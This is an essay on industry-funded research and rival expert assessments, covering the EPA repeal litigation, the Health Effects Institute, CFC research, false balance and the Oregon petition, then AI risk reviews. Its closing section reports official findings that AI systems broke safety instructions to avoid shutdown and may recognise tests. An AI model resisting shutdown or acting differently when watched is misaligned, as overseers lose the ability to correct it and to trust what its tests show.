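Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA formally published it. Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories followed in March, along with the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit is hearing the challenges together.

The EPA maintains that *Massachusetts v. EPA* never examined the 2009 finding, and that later Supreme Court decisions have narrowed what agencies may do without clear instructions from Congress. Its opponents reply that the Court has already rejected the agency's main arguments. Many also object that the EPA replaced the panel's work with new modelling after the comment period closed, so nobody could challenge the new figures before the rule became final. In July they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days while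 the agency considered their petitions for reconsideration. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, called their reasons "beyond trivial" in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*.

On 5 October the court refused to pause the case. It also denied a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. By December 2026 the court had not ruled on whether the repeal was lawful, and the repeal had been in effect since 20 April.

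## Two industry-funded research bodies whose results supported regulation

The Health Effects Institute and the Fluorocarbon Program Panel both took money from companies and funded research that strengthened the case for regulating those companies' products. The institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with money from the EPA and vehicle makers, and outside scientists choose its projects. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals set up the panel in 1972 and chose its projects themselves.

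### How the Health Effects Institute is run

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and a presentation by the Health Effects Institute describes the research of those years as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the carmakers' chief executives decided to fund research through the institute, a separate non-profit, instead. Its first chairman, Archibald Cox, came from neither side. He was a law professor who had investigated President Nixon as Watergate special prosecutor. By the time the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the institute in *Air Quality Standards* (1986), the EPA was sharing the cost with 24 car and engine makers.

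This is arm's-length funding, in which sponsors pay for research but other people choose, supervise and publish it. HigherGov, a site that compiles federal spending data, reproduces the EPA's description of how the institute works. The sponsors help identify research needs for a five-year plan. A research committee then invites proposals, outside experts assess them, and the committee decides which to fund. The board of directors gives final approval after checking how the committee made its selection. When a study ends, a separate review committee examines the results and writes a commentary on their strengths and weaknesses. The institute has to produce a report on every study it funds, so a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome result.

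The board could in principle block a study, so the arrangement depends on directors who are independent of both sponsors. The committees' independence is easier to check. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 20 people who served on the research and review committees that year, all from universities. Having two sponsors with opposing interests also helps, because each has a reason to object if the other pressures a researcher.

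### The reanalysis of the air pollution studies

In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking, body weight, occupation and some illnesses, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The 95% confidence interval was 8% to 47%, according to *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*. A second study, which used American Cancer Society data on more than 500,000 people in 151 cities, also linked pollution to deaths from heart and lung disease, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1995.

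The EPA relied on both studies in 1997, when it first set a standard for fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. They had some reason to, since a relative risk of 1.26 is small enough for confounding to be a serious concern, as it was with second-hand smoke. Outsiders also couldn't check the data, because the researchers kept participants' health records confidential. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts that opponents attacked the Six Cities work as "secret science" and that its findings would be expensive for power plants that burned fossil fuels.

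The EPA, industry and campaign groups all called for an independent reanalysis, so the institute gave an outside team access to the data while protecting participants' privacy. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues worked in two stages and published their results in 2000 as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*. They first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. For the Six Cities study, they compared the original researchers' data file with questionnaires and death certificates.

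| Item | Records checked | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to dust at work | 249 | 14 |
| Exposure to fumes at work | 249 | 15 |
| Date of death | 250 | 2 |
| Cause of death | 250 | 2 |

The audit also found a programming error that had cut follow-up short in five of the six cities. Correcting it added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), or about 1% of the total. These mistakes made no important difference to the estimated risk, and the team reproduced the 26% increase.

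In the second stage, Krewski and colleagues tried different statistical models. For the Cancer Society data, they combined information about each person with information about each metropolitan area, including income, poverty and unemployment. If polluted cities had higher death rates only because they were poorer, the link between pollution and death rates should have disappeared once the model accounted for poverty. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that these social factors did not explain the link.

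Two findings complicated the results. Pollution appeared to be less dangerous for people with more education, and death rates also rose with sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil. The sulphur dioxide finding left some doubt about whether fine particles alone explained the higher death rates. A sponsor that wanted a clear verdict for or against the EPA might have left it out.

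### The fine particle standard and the institute's funding

The reanalysis came three years after the 1997 standard, so it can't have caused it. But it made the standard harder to attack, because the independent check the critics had asked for confirmed the studies. In 2009 the institute published a longer analysis of the Cancer Society data, which suggested that fine particles might cause many more deaths from heart disease than scientists had thought (DieselNet, *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution*, 2009). In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, and a federal appeals court upheld the new limit in June 2026 (Jones, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, 2026). Many other scientists had contributed evidence by then, so the institute can take only part of the credit.

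Even when evidence is good, an agency may decide not to use it. In January 2026, Feldscher reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it set pollution limits.

The EPA still funds the institute, but at a lower level. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records a grant of $25 million for the five years to March 2025. The next five-year grant, which began that September, is worth $15 million, or 40% less. The EPA had announced in July that it was closing its own Office of Research and Development, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), and the new grant came from its air pollution office. If the vehicle makers had matched the earlier grant and kept up their payments, they would now supply more than 60% of the joint funding, which would weaken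 the balance between the two sponsors.

In 2025 the institute listed 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, and it continued to publish results that some of them might not have welcomed. One team it funded found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, but found little benefit from local measures against traffic congestion.

### The Fluorocarbon Program Panel

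Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In July 1972 DuPont, the largest producer, invited its competitors to a seminar on what happened to these gases after they escaped into the air. Nobody yet had evidence that the gases did any damage. Fifteen companies sent representatives, who agreed to fund research through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body. Each company had one vote on the panel that directed the research and evaluated proposals, according to *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere*, a summary prepared for the industry (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985). The panel was therefore a research council without the institute's main safeguards.

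In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many of the ozone molecules that protect the Earth from ultraviolet light. The panel responded by expanding its programme. By June 1985 it had reviewed about 580 proposals and committed $16.9 million, nearly a third of it to measurements in the atmosphere.

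Much of this money went to questions whose answers could hurt the companies. For example, chlorine might have turned in steps into perchloric acid, a stable compound that would not have destroyed ozone. John Birks, a chemist at the University of Illinois, used the panel's money to measure the reactions and found them much too slow to matter. His result ruled out one way CFCs might have been harmless. Block and colleagues also list research priorities that the National Academy of Sciences had recommended, all of which the panel or its member companies had funded at least in part.

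The panel's public statements deserved less trust than its research. In 1981 it sent a UN committee its own assessment of Molina and Rowland's theory, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981). The assessment opened with evidence of slight increases in ozone, but the association acknowledged in its progress report to the same meeting, *Summary of Recent Research Results* (1981), that the increase during the 1970s was not statistically significant.

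In June 1985 the industry still held that there was time for more experiments "without significant risk". This view had some basis, because the National Academy's forecasts of ozone loss had fallen from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. But that spring British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that was far larger and had appeared far sooner than anyone had predicted.

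### Why DuPont stopped making CFCs

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost any assumptions. Senior managers accepted this and publicly supported international limits, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve production by the end of the century.

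DuPont supported the treaty but resisted anything stronger. When three senators asked it to stop making CFCs, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The letter appears in *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The industry had long insisted on measurements rather than theory alone, and the report provided them. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. He and Steed recommended cutting production, and in less than a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

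Heckert said that DuPont had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. Another company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe thought DuPont's commercial interests were at least as important as the evidence. American consumers and regulators had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, leaving producers with too much capacity. Prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skills to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. It had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

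These interests explain why DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, but not fully why it did so in March 1988. The economics of substitutes had hardly changed in the three weeks since Heckert's letter, while the evidence had changed a great deal. The timing can't completely separate the two explanations, because the new findings also made stricter rules likely, as DuPont's managers understood, and one executive wanted to announce a phase-out before competitors could take the credit. The decision still carried commercial risk, since substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

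DuPont's later behaviour also suggests mixed motives. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In 1991, after it had invested in substitutes, its executives took new ozone measurements to the head of the EPA and urged him to speed up the timetable. Yet the company continued to defend some of those substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less severely. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty required scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives, and the same is probably true of DuPont's decision.

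British scientists and government-led research made the decisive discoveries, and the Fluorocarbon Program Panel contributed less directly. For example, the trade association's data on CFC production, which DuPont had helped to organise, showed Steed and McFarland how fast output was growing. The companies had also paid for research of this kind for sixteen years, which would have made the results awkward to dismiss.

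### What arm's-length funding can and cannot do

The chemical companies learned more about the dangers of their product than the tobacco companies did, because they paid for studies that could have confirmed the case against it. They did so through a panel on which every company had a vote, while the tobacco companies' council had an advisory board of outside scientists and looked more independent. The choice of questions therefore mattered more than who judged the applications. Commercial alternatives may have mattered too. DuPont could sell other refrigerants and carmakers could build cleaner engines, but cigarette companies had no comparable alternative and had more to lose from a clear answer.

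Arm's-length funding helps most with interpreting results, where the Fluorocarbon Program Panel was weakest. The panel's member companies chose the studies and then told governments what the evidence meant. At the Health Effects Institute, a committee that did not choose the studies writes the commentary on them, and neither sponsor edits it.

Critics can still object that joint funding is slow. The institute's studies of low levels of pollution produced their first reports in 2019 and their last in 2022, according to *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*. A regulator who waited for every such project would give the sponsors years of delay, whatever the results. In the 1970s DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while the industry continued its research. The EPA avoided this delay in 1997 by setting its standard first and having the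 evidence checked afterwards.

Joint funding can also narrow the range of questions studied. The institute's committees choose freely among proposals, but the sponsors help decide beforehand which subjects the five-year plan covers. Under its current EPA grant, the institute expects to invite proposals only about once a year, for four to eight studies each time, so a subject left out of the plan may wait a long time. The plans do include subjects that could be awkward for the sponsors, such as whether vehicle regulations improve health, and pollution from tyres and brakes, which electric cars also produce.

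The objection about respectability is harder to answer. The institute's supporters in 2025 included ExxonMobil, which had once given money to the Heartland Institute, and the American Petroleum Institute, a founding member of the Global Climate Coalition. Ford and General Motors, which also sponsor the institute, had representatives on the coalition's science committee in the 1990s. A company can point to the impartial research it supports on one subject while funding something different on another.

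Companies that sponsor a reanalysis directly get less of this benefit. Industry groups paid for a new analysis of lung cancer among miners exposed to diesel exhaust. *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer* acknowledges that the scientists expected some people to accuse the sponsors of influencing it. Their work may have been sound, but they had no independent institute between them and the companies to help them show it.

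## What visible expert disagreement does to public opinion

When people who can't check the evidence see two experts disagree, they may conclude that the question is open. The tobacco companies relied on this in the Frank Statement, and rival panels rely on it too. The inference is often sensible, because disagreement among specialists usually reflects real uncertainty, but it is mistaken when nearly the whole field agrees with one of the two experts.

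### Balance in newspapers

Journalists who can't check a scientific claim often report both sides instead. Critics call this false balance when the evidence strongly favours one side. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured false balance in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Of the 636 news articles on global warming they sampled from 1988 to 2002, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to it. About 53% of these gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human role, 6% reported both but emphasised doubts about it, and 6% reported only the human role.

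Coverage of climate change in 1988 and 1989 mostly emphasised human causes. Balanced coverage became the norm in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began to appear regularly in the news.

Boykoff and Boykoff counted balance as bias throughout the period. But the IPCC did not report a "discernible human influence" until 1995, so a balanced article from 1991 may have been closer to the science than a balanced article from 2001. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study confused scientific findings with what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff had also treated balance as bias in articles about policy, where they found balance 78% of the time. Scientists can show that emissions are warming the planet, but whether cuts should be voluntary or compulsory is partly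 a political question.

False balance later became much less common. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* examined 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published between 2005 and 2019. Its lead author, Lucy McAllister, told Cosmos that nine out of ten articles accurately reported the human contribution to climate change. Historically conservative papers, such as Australia's *Daily Telegraph*, were significantly less accurate. By the time the Heartland Institute's panel published its 2013 volume, a sponsor could no longer count on most newspapers to give its experts equal space.

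### A few dissenting experts

In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they were told about how much scientists agreed. Learning that even a small minority of scientists were sceptical made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate.

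Aklin and Urpelainen inferred that the public assumes almost all scientists agree until someone says otherwise. That seems doubtful for climate change, because Americans in later experiments typically estimated agreement at only 55% to 73% before reading anything. Another possibility is that any figure for scientific agreement reminds people that some scientists dissent. Under either explanation, a sponsor doesn't need to recruit half the experts in a field to create doubt.

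An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this on films and economics, topics on which few people already have strong opinions. In three online experiments with 184 to 281 participants each, everyone saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. Participants then estimated each film's overall score.

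The two excerpts made people worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The smallest effect is slight. In the first experiment, people who read the excerpts rated acclaimed films 88.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 90.0 among people who saw only the counts. The effect was largest when Koehler asked participants to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it.

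In a fourth experiment, 393 people each read one statement on which a panel of leading economists had voted. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages, and some also read one comment from each side. When economists mostly agreed, the comments made people perceive less agreement and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on more divided questions.

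This effect was also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the policy answers. It was not statistically significant when Koehler asked how many of 20 additional economists would agree with the statement, perhaps because people could work that out from the percentages. He suggests that readers don't fully allow for how the comments were selected. A reader of a rival panel's report could make the same mistake by forgetting that the sponsor chose the authors.

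Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested the effect of false balance about climate change on 714 Americans. Some read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. These readers estimated, on average, that 63.5% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. A control group that read nothing estimated 68.9%. Support for climate policies hardly differed, at 3.50 and 3.55 on the survey's scale.

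Other experiments found broader effects. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) found, according to Cook and colleagues, that false balance also reduced support for cutting emissions, most strongly among conservatives and not at all among liberals. Northwestern University (2022) announced that its researchers had found false balance could make people doubt the scientific consensus. In those experiments, a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight readers gave to the contrarian view, so telling people where most experts stand appears to help, even if it doesn't remove the effect.

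### The Oregon petition

The Global Warming Petition Project, better known as the Oregon petition, presents thousands of dissenters instead of one or two. According to its website, more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement that there is no scientific evidence that carbon dioxide emissions will cause "catastrophic heating" in the foreseeable future.

The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, runs the project. In 1998 it mailed the petition to scientists across the United States with an article that played down the dangers of carbon dioxide. The article imitated the typeface and layout of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The covering letter came from Frederick Seitz, the academy's former president, who had attacked the IPCC's second report two years earlier. The academy responded that it had nothing to do with the petition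 and that the article had not appeared in its journal or any other peer-reviewed journal.

Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign the statement. Cook and colleagues calculate that the signatories make up about 0.3% of the 10.6 million Americans who have earned science degrees since 1970–71, and report that more than 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. The statement is also narrow enough that someone could sign it and still believe that humans are warming the planet.

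van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, used the petition to test how well a statement of the scientific consensus survives an attack. They had asked 1,000 Americans about six common contrarian claims, and the claim that scientists disagree was both the most familiar and the most convincing. For the main experiment they recruited 2,167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read one or more messages, and then estimated it again.

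| What participants saw | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control group) | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| A pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists agree | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| The pie chart, a general warning, then the petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
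| The pie chart, a general and a detailed warning, then the petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the effect of the pie chart. The petition lowered estimates by 9 points among people who saw it alone, but it erased a gain of about 20 points among people who had just learned of the consensus. Republicans who saw both ended up 8 points below where they had started, almost as low as if they had seen only the petition.

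The general warning said that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest that scientists disagree. The detailed warning criticised the petition, pointing out that some signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. The general warning preserved about a third of the pie chart's effect, and the two warnings together preserved about two-thirds. Psychologists call this inoculation because people see a weakened form of a misleading argument, with its refutation, before the full version.

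Every participant who read a warning had also seen the pie chart, and the general warning repeated that almost all scientists agree, so the experiment can't show what a warning would achieve by itself. Participants who had just read "97%" could also repeat the number without becoming more convinced about climate change.

### Replications

Cook and colleagues tested text from the petition's website on another sample of Americans (392 people). Those who read it put scientific agreement at 44.5% on average, compared with 54.5% in the control group. They reported no statistically significant overall effect of the petition, but their analysis also included people who had read a warning first. A simple comparison of the two groups, using the published averages, would be significant. The petition also polarised readers. Strong supporters of free markets became less likely to accept human-caused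 warming, while people with little support for free markets became more likely to do so.

Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated this experiment with 629 people in Germany and found almost no effect. Readers of the petition text estimated expert agreement at 75.0%, compared with 77.5% in the control group, a statistically insignificant difference. The warning also made hardly any difference. Germans are less sceptical about climate change than Americans, and 63% of the participants had university degrees, so the text may have had fewer existing doubts to reinforce. The researchers had also shortened the texts and mentioned a similar German declaration with fewer signatories.

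Two teams repeated the van der Linden experiment, registering their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Williams and Bond recruited 792 people for *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, which shares the original paper's title. They confirmed that stating the consensus raised estimates of agreement, but found that adding a warning protected people no better than stating the consensus alone.

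Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020), in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, did find that a warning helped. They waited a week before showing participants the misinformation. By then the effect of the consensus message had partly faded, but the protection from the warning had not. Since van der Linden worked on both the original study and this replication, an independent team's failure to replicate the effect is good reason to be cautious about warnings. There is stronger evidence that the petition lowers Americans' estimates of scientific agreement.

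More recent work suggests that visible disagreement can affect more than estimates of the scientific consensus. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a reanalysis by Logemann, Rode, Maertens and van der Linden of two American experiments with 207 and 755 participants. In both, a message about scientists who rejected human-caused warming lowered participants' estimates of the consensus. In the larger experiment, it also reduced belief in human causes, worry about climate change and willingness to support action. The samples were not nationally representative, and many participants were liberal.

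### Knowing who paid

These experiments give only indirect evidence on whether naming a sponsor would reduce the effect. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the organisers' names from the petition, so participants could not take the source into account. Neither their study nor the one by Cook and colleagues compared the same message with and without a statement of who had funded it.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments that warned participants about motives and tactics. Cook and colleagues told some participants how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public before showing them the false-balance article. These participants estimated scientific agreement at 70.0%, about the same as the control group, and trusted contrarian scientists less than people who read the article without a warning. In the petition experiment, the warning featured an old advertisement in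 which 20,679 physicians supposedly endorsed Lucky Strike cigarettes. This warning did not mention the petition, but it prevented most of the fall in estimated agreement.

Readers of those warnings learned how the tactic worked, which is much more than they would learn from a line at the end of a paper disclosing that a company paid for it. In experiments at Northwestern University, false balance had a similar effect whatever the source of the contrarian view, which also gives some reason to doubt that a short disclosure would be enough.

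Warnings could also discourage people from reading weak sources. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned participants about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food, then let them choose what to read. The warnings made people less likely to click on unreliable headlines.

A warning about motives can also reduce trust in a critic who is right. Some industry-funded criticism of the EPA's report on second-hand smoke was fair, and a reader who had learned to distrust all such criticism would have missed it. The detailed warning about the Oregon petition largely avoided this problem by giving people checkable facts about the signatures.

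### From opinion to legislation

Most of these experiments mainly changed people's estimates of how many scientists agreed. Support for action changed less or not at all. Even the pie chart in the van der Linden experiment, which raised estimates of agreement by almost 20 points, only slightly increased support for public action.

Participants usually read one or two short texts and answered questions straight away. Outside an experiment, people may see similar messages for years, so the effects could build up. They could also fade between exposures, or make little difference to people who have already taken a side. Experiments may understate the total effect because the control groups had already lived through years of false balance. Researchers therefore can't calculate the effect of a decade of news coverage by multiplying the effect of a single article.

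It is harder still to show that public doubt stopped any laws. Boykoff and Boykoff argued that balanced coverage had played a significant role in the lack of international action on climate change, but they did not measure its effect on readers or governments. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) countered that surveys showed the American public already strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. This is compatible with the experiments, since a person can believe that most scientists agree and still guess that 70% do when the figure is 97%. But it weakens the argument that the United States failed to act because its voters thought the science was unsettled.

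The legislative history doesn't show that visible expert disagreement changed public opinion either. The Senate had enough reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol without doubting the science, and lobbying and Senate politics can help explain why the Waxman-Markey bill failed, even if public opinion didn't change. Visible disagreement may still have influenced legislators directly, or given those who already opposed a bill a respectable reason to vote against it, but surveys of the general public can't test either possibility.

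## How rival assessments of AI risk could arise

Governments began to commission reviews of AI risk only in 2023. Companies that train AI models have reason to care about the conclusions of these reviews, because a finding that the most capable models are dangerous could lead to licensing, delays or bans. The most disputed danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, official reviewers think this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down.

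### The official assessments

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a regular review of the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), appeared in February 2026 and summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to make them safer. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but according to Bengio and colleagues the experts had full discretion over the text, so governments could not hold up a sentence the way they can when they approve an IPCC summary. The contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually.

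The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would give every country "rigorous, independent scientific insight", according to Euronews (2026). The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting, and its first full report is due in 2027.

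Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and at least three other members of the UN panel contributed to it. Agreement between the report and the panel is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if no one had worked on both.

According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is.

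The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sounded more urgent in July. It said that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give more autonomy to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It also said that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them. If they do, a good result in a safety test may not show how a model will behave in use.

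Bengio said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This claim is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, so a critic could accept it and still argue that the danger is remote. A counter-assessment would therefore not have to contradict the panel's evidence.

The US Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its reports covered how safely particular AI systems performed, rather than loss of control in general. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

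### Research paid for by AI companies

The tobacco companies' research council paid for honest science that mostly did not test whether cigarettes cause cancer. AI companies could do something similar, because they already pay for much of the research in their field.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla directly compared large technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argued that both industries funded universities to appear responsible, to influence which questions researchers ask and to find sympathetic academics. They also looked up the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

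The Abdallas' figures show that companies have the opportunity to influence academics, but not that companies have changed any results. Unlike Barnes and Bero, who studied reviews of second-hand smoke, the Abdallas did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Computer scientists also have ordinary reasons to take company money, since experiments with large models need computing power that few universities can afford.

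Companies have also hired many of the people who might otherwise check their work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

The closest existing body to a research council is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research with several philanthropists, and it publishes technical papers in its own name. But the fund pays for tests of dangerous capabilities, as if a tobacco research council had paid for studies of whether cigarettes cause cancer.

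Such a fund would look more like the tobacco council if it refused to compare the safety of its members' products, as the council refused to compare cigarette brands. The same would be true if company lawyers began choosing some of its studies, as they did with the council's special projects. Neither appears to have happened so far, although the tobacco lawyers' role became widely known only after litigation made the files public.

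### A parallel review

No one appears to have published an AI counterpart to the Heartland Institute's climate reports, with its own panel, chapters and summary for policymakers. It may be too early for one, since the Heartland panel's first report came out 18 years after the IPCC's first.

The AI industry does fund political campaigning. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC runs advertisements to persuade people to vote for or against someone. These advertisements aren't presented as a review of the scientific evidence, so they aren't a counter-assessment, even if they do more to stop a law than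 a counter-assessment could.

An online campaign against people who warn about AI intensified in September 2026, after Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely read warning. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a collection of more than 10,000 Twitter posts, sorted into nine lines of attack. Some posts attacked effective altruism, a charitable movement many of whose supporters worry about AI, as a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the testing organisation METR or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People can make all of these attacks without disputing any finding in the official assessments.

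Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and similar groups. However, he searched for accounts promoting these arguments, so his figures don't measure their share of the wider debate. The surge after Coxon's resignation could reflect a coordinated campaign or many people reacting to the same news. Johnston clearly sympathises with the targets, though he acknowledges that some frequent posters had no known industry ties and that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

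AI safety organisations also use paid publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes influencer videos they backed at a time when discontent with AI companies was bringing them allies on both the left and the right.

One reason nobody has needed a parallel review may be that attacking the motives of people who warn about AI, as the campaigns have done, takes much less work than writing a thousand pages on whether those people are right. A sponsor would have more use for a review if a court or regulator had to base its decision on scientific evidence, as the EPA did in 2009.

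### An official body drawn from the industry

President Trump set up a task force on AI, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. At its first official meeting, in October 2026, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The council has close ties to the industry. It is to examine threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that could either help or harm, and "model control and accountability".

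The council's first 13 appointees were nearly all technology executives. Some of their companies build AI models or sell the chips and computing power that run them, so the report could affect their profits. Under earlier presidents, academic scientists made up much of the council.

In November the White House still described the report as commissioned, and there was no sign of publication by early December. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, but that deadline may not apply to the council's report.

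The membership is not enough to predict what the council will conclude. "Model control" might mean preventing a loss of control or something narrower, such as who may use a model. Executives know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and several leaders of AI companies have called for ways to slow development. The report would not necessarily be a counter-assessment. It could summarise the existing assessments fairly, or be the American alternative to a UN panel that the United States voted against.

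The experience of the Energy Department's climate panel suggests checking, when the report appears, whether its writers held a range of views and whether outside experts reviewed the text before officials used it. Unlike that panel, the President's council has long operated openly as an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so people who object to its balance or secrecy could cite that law.

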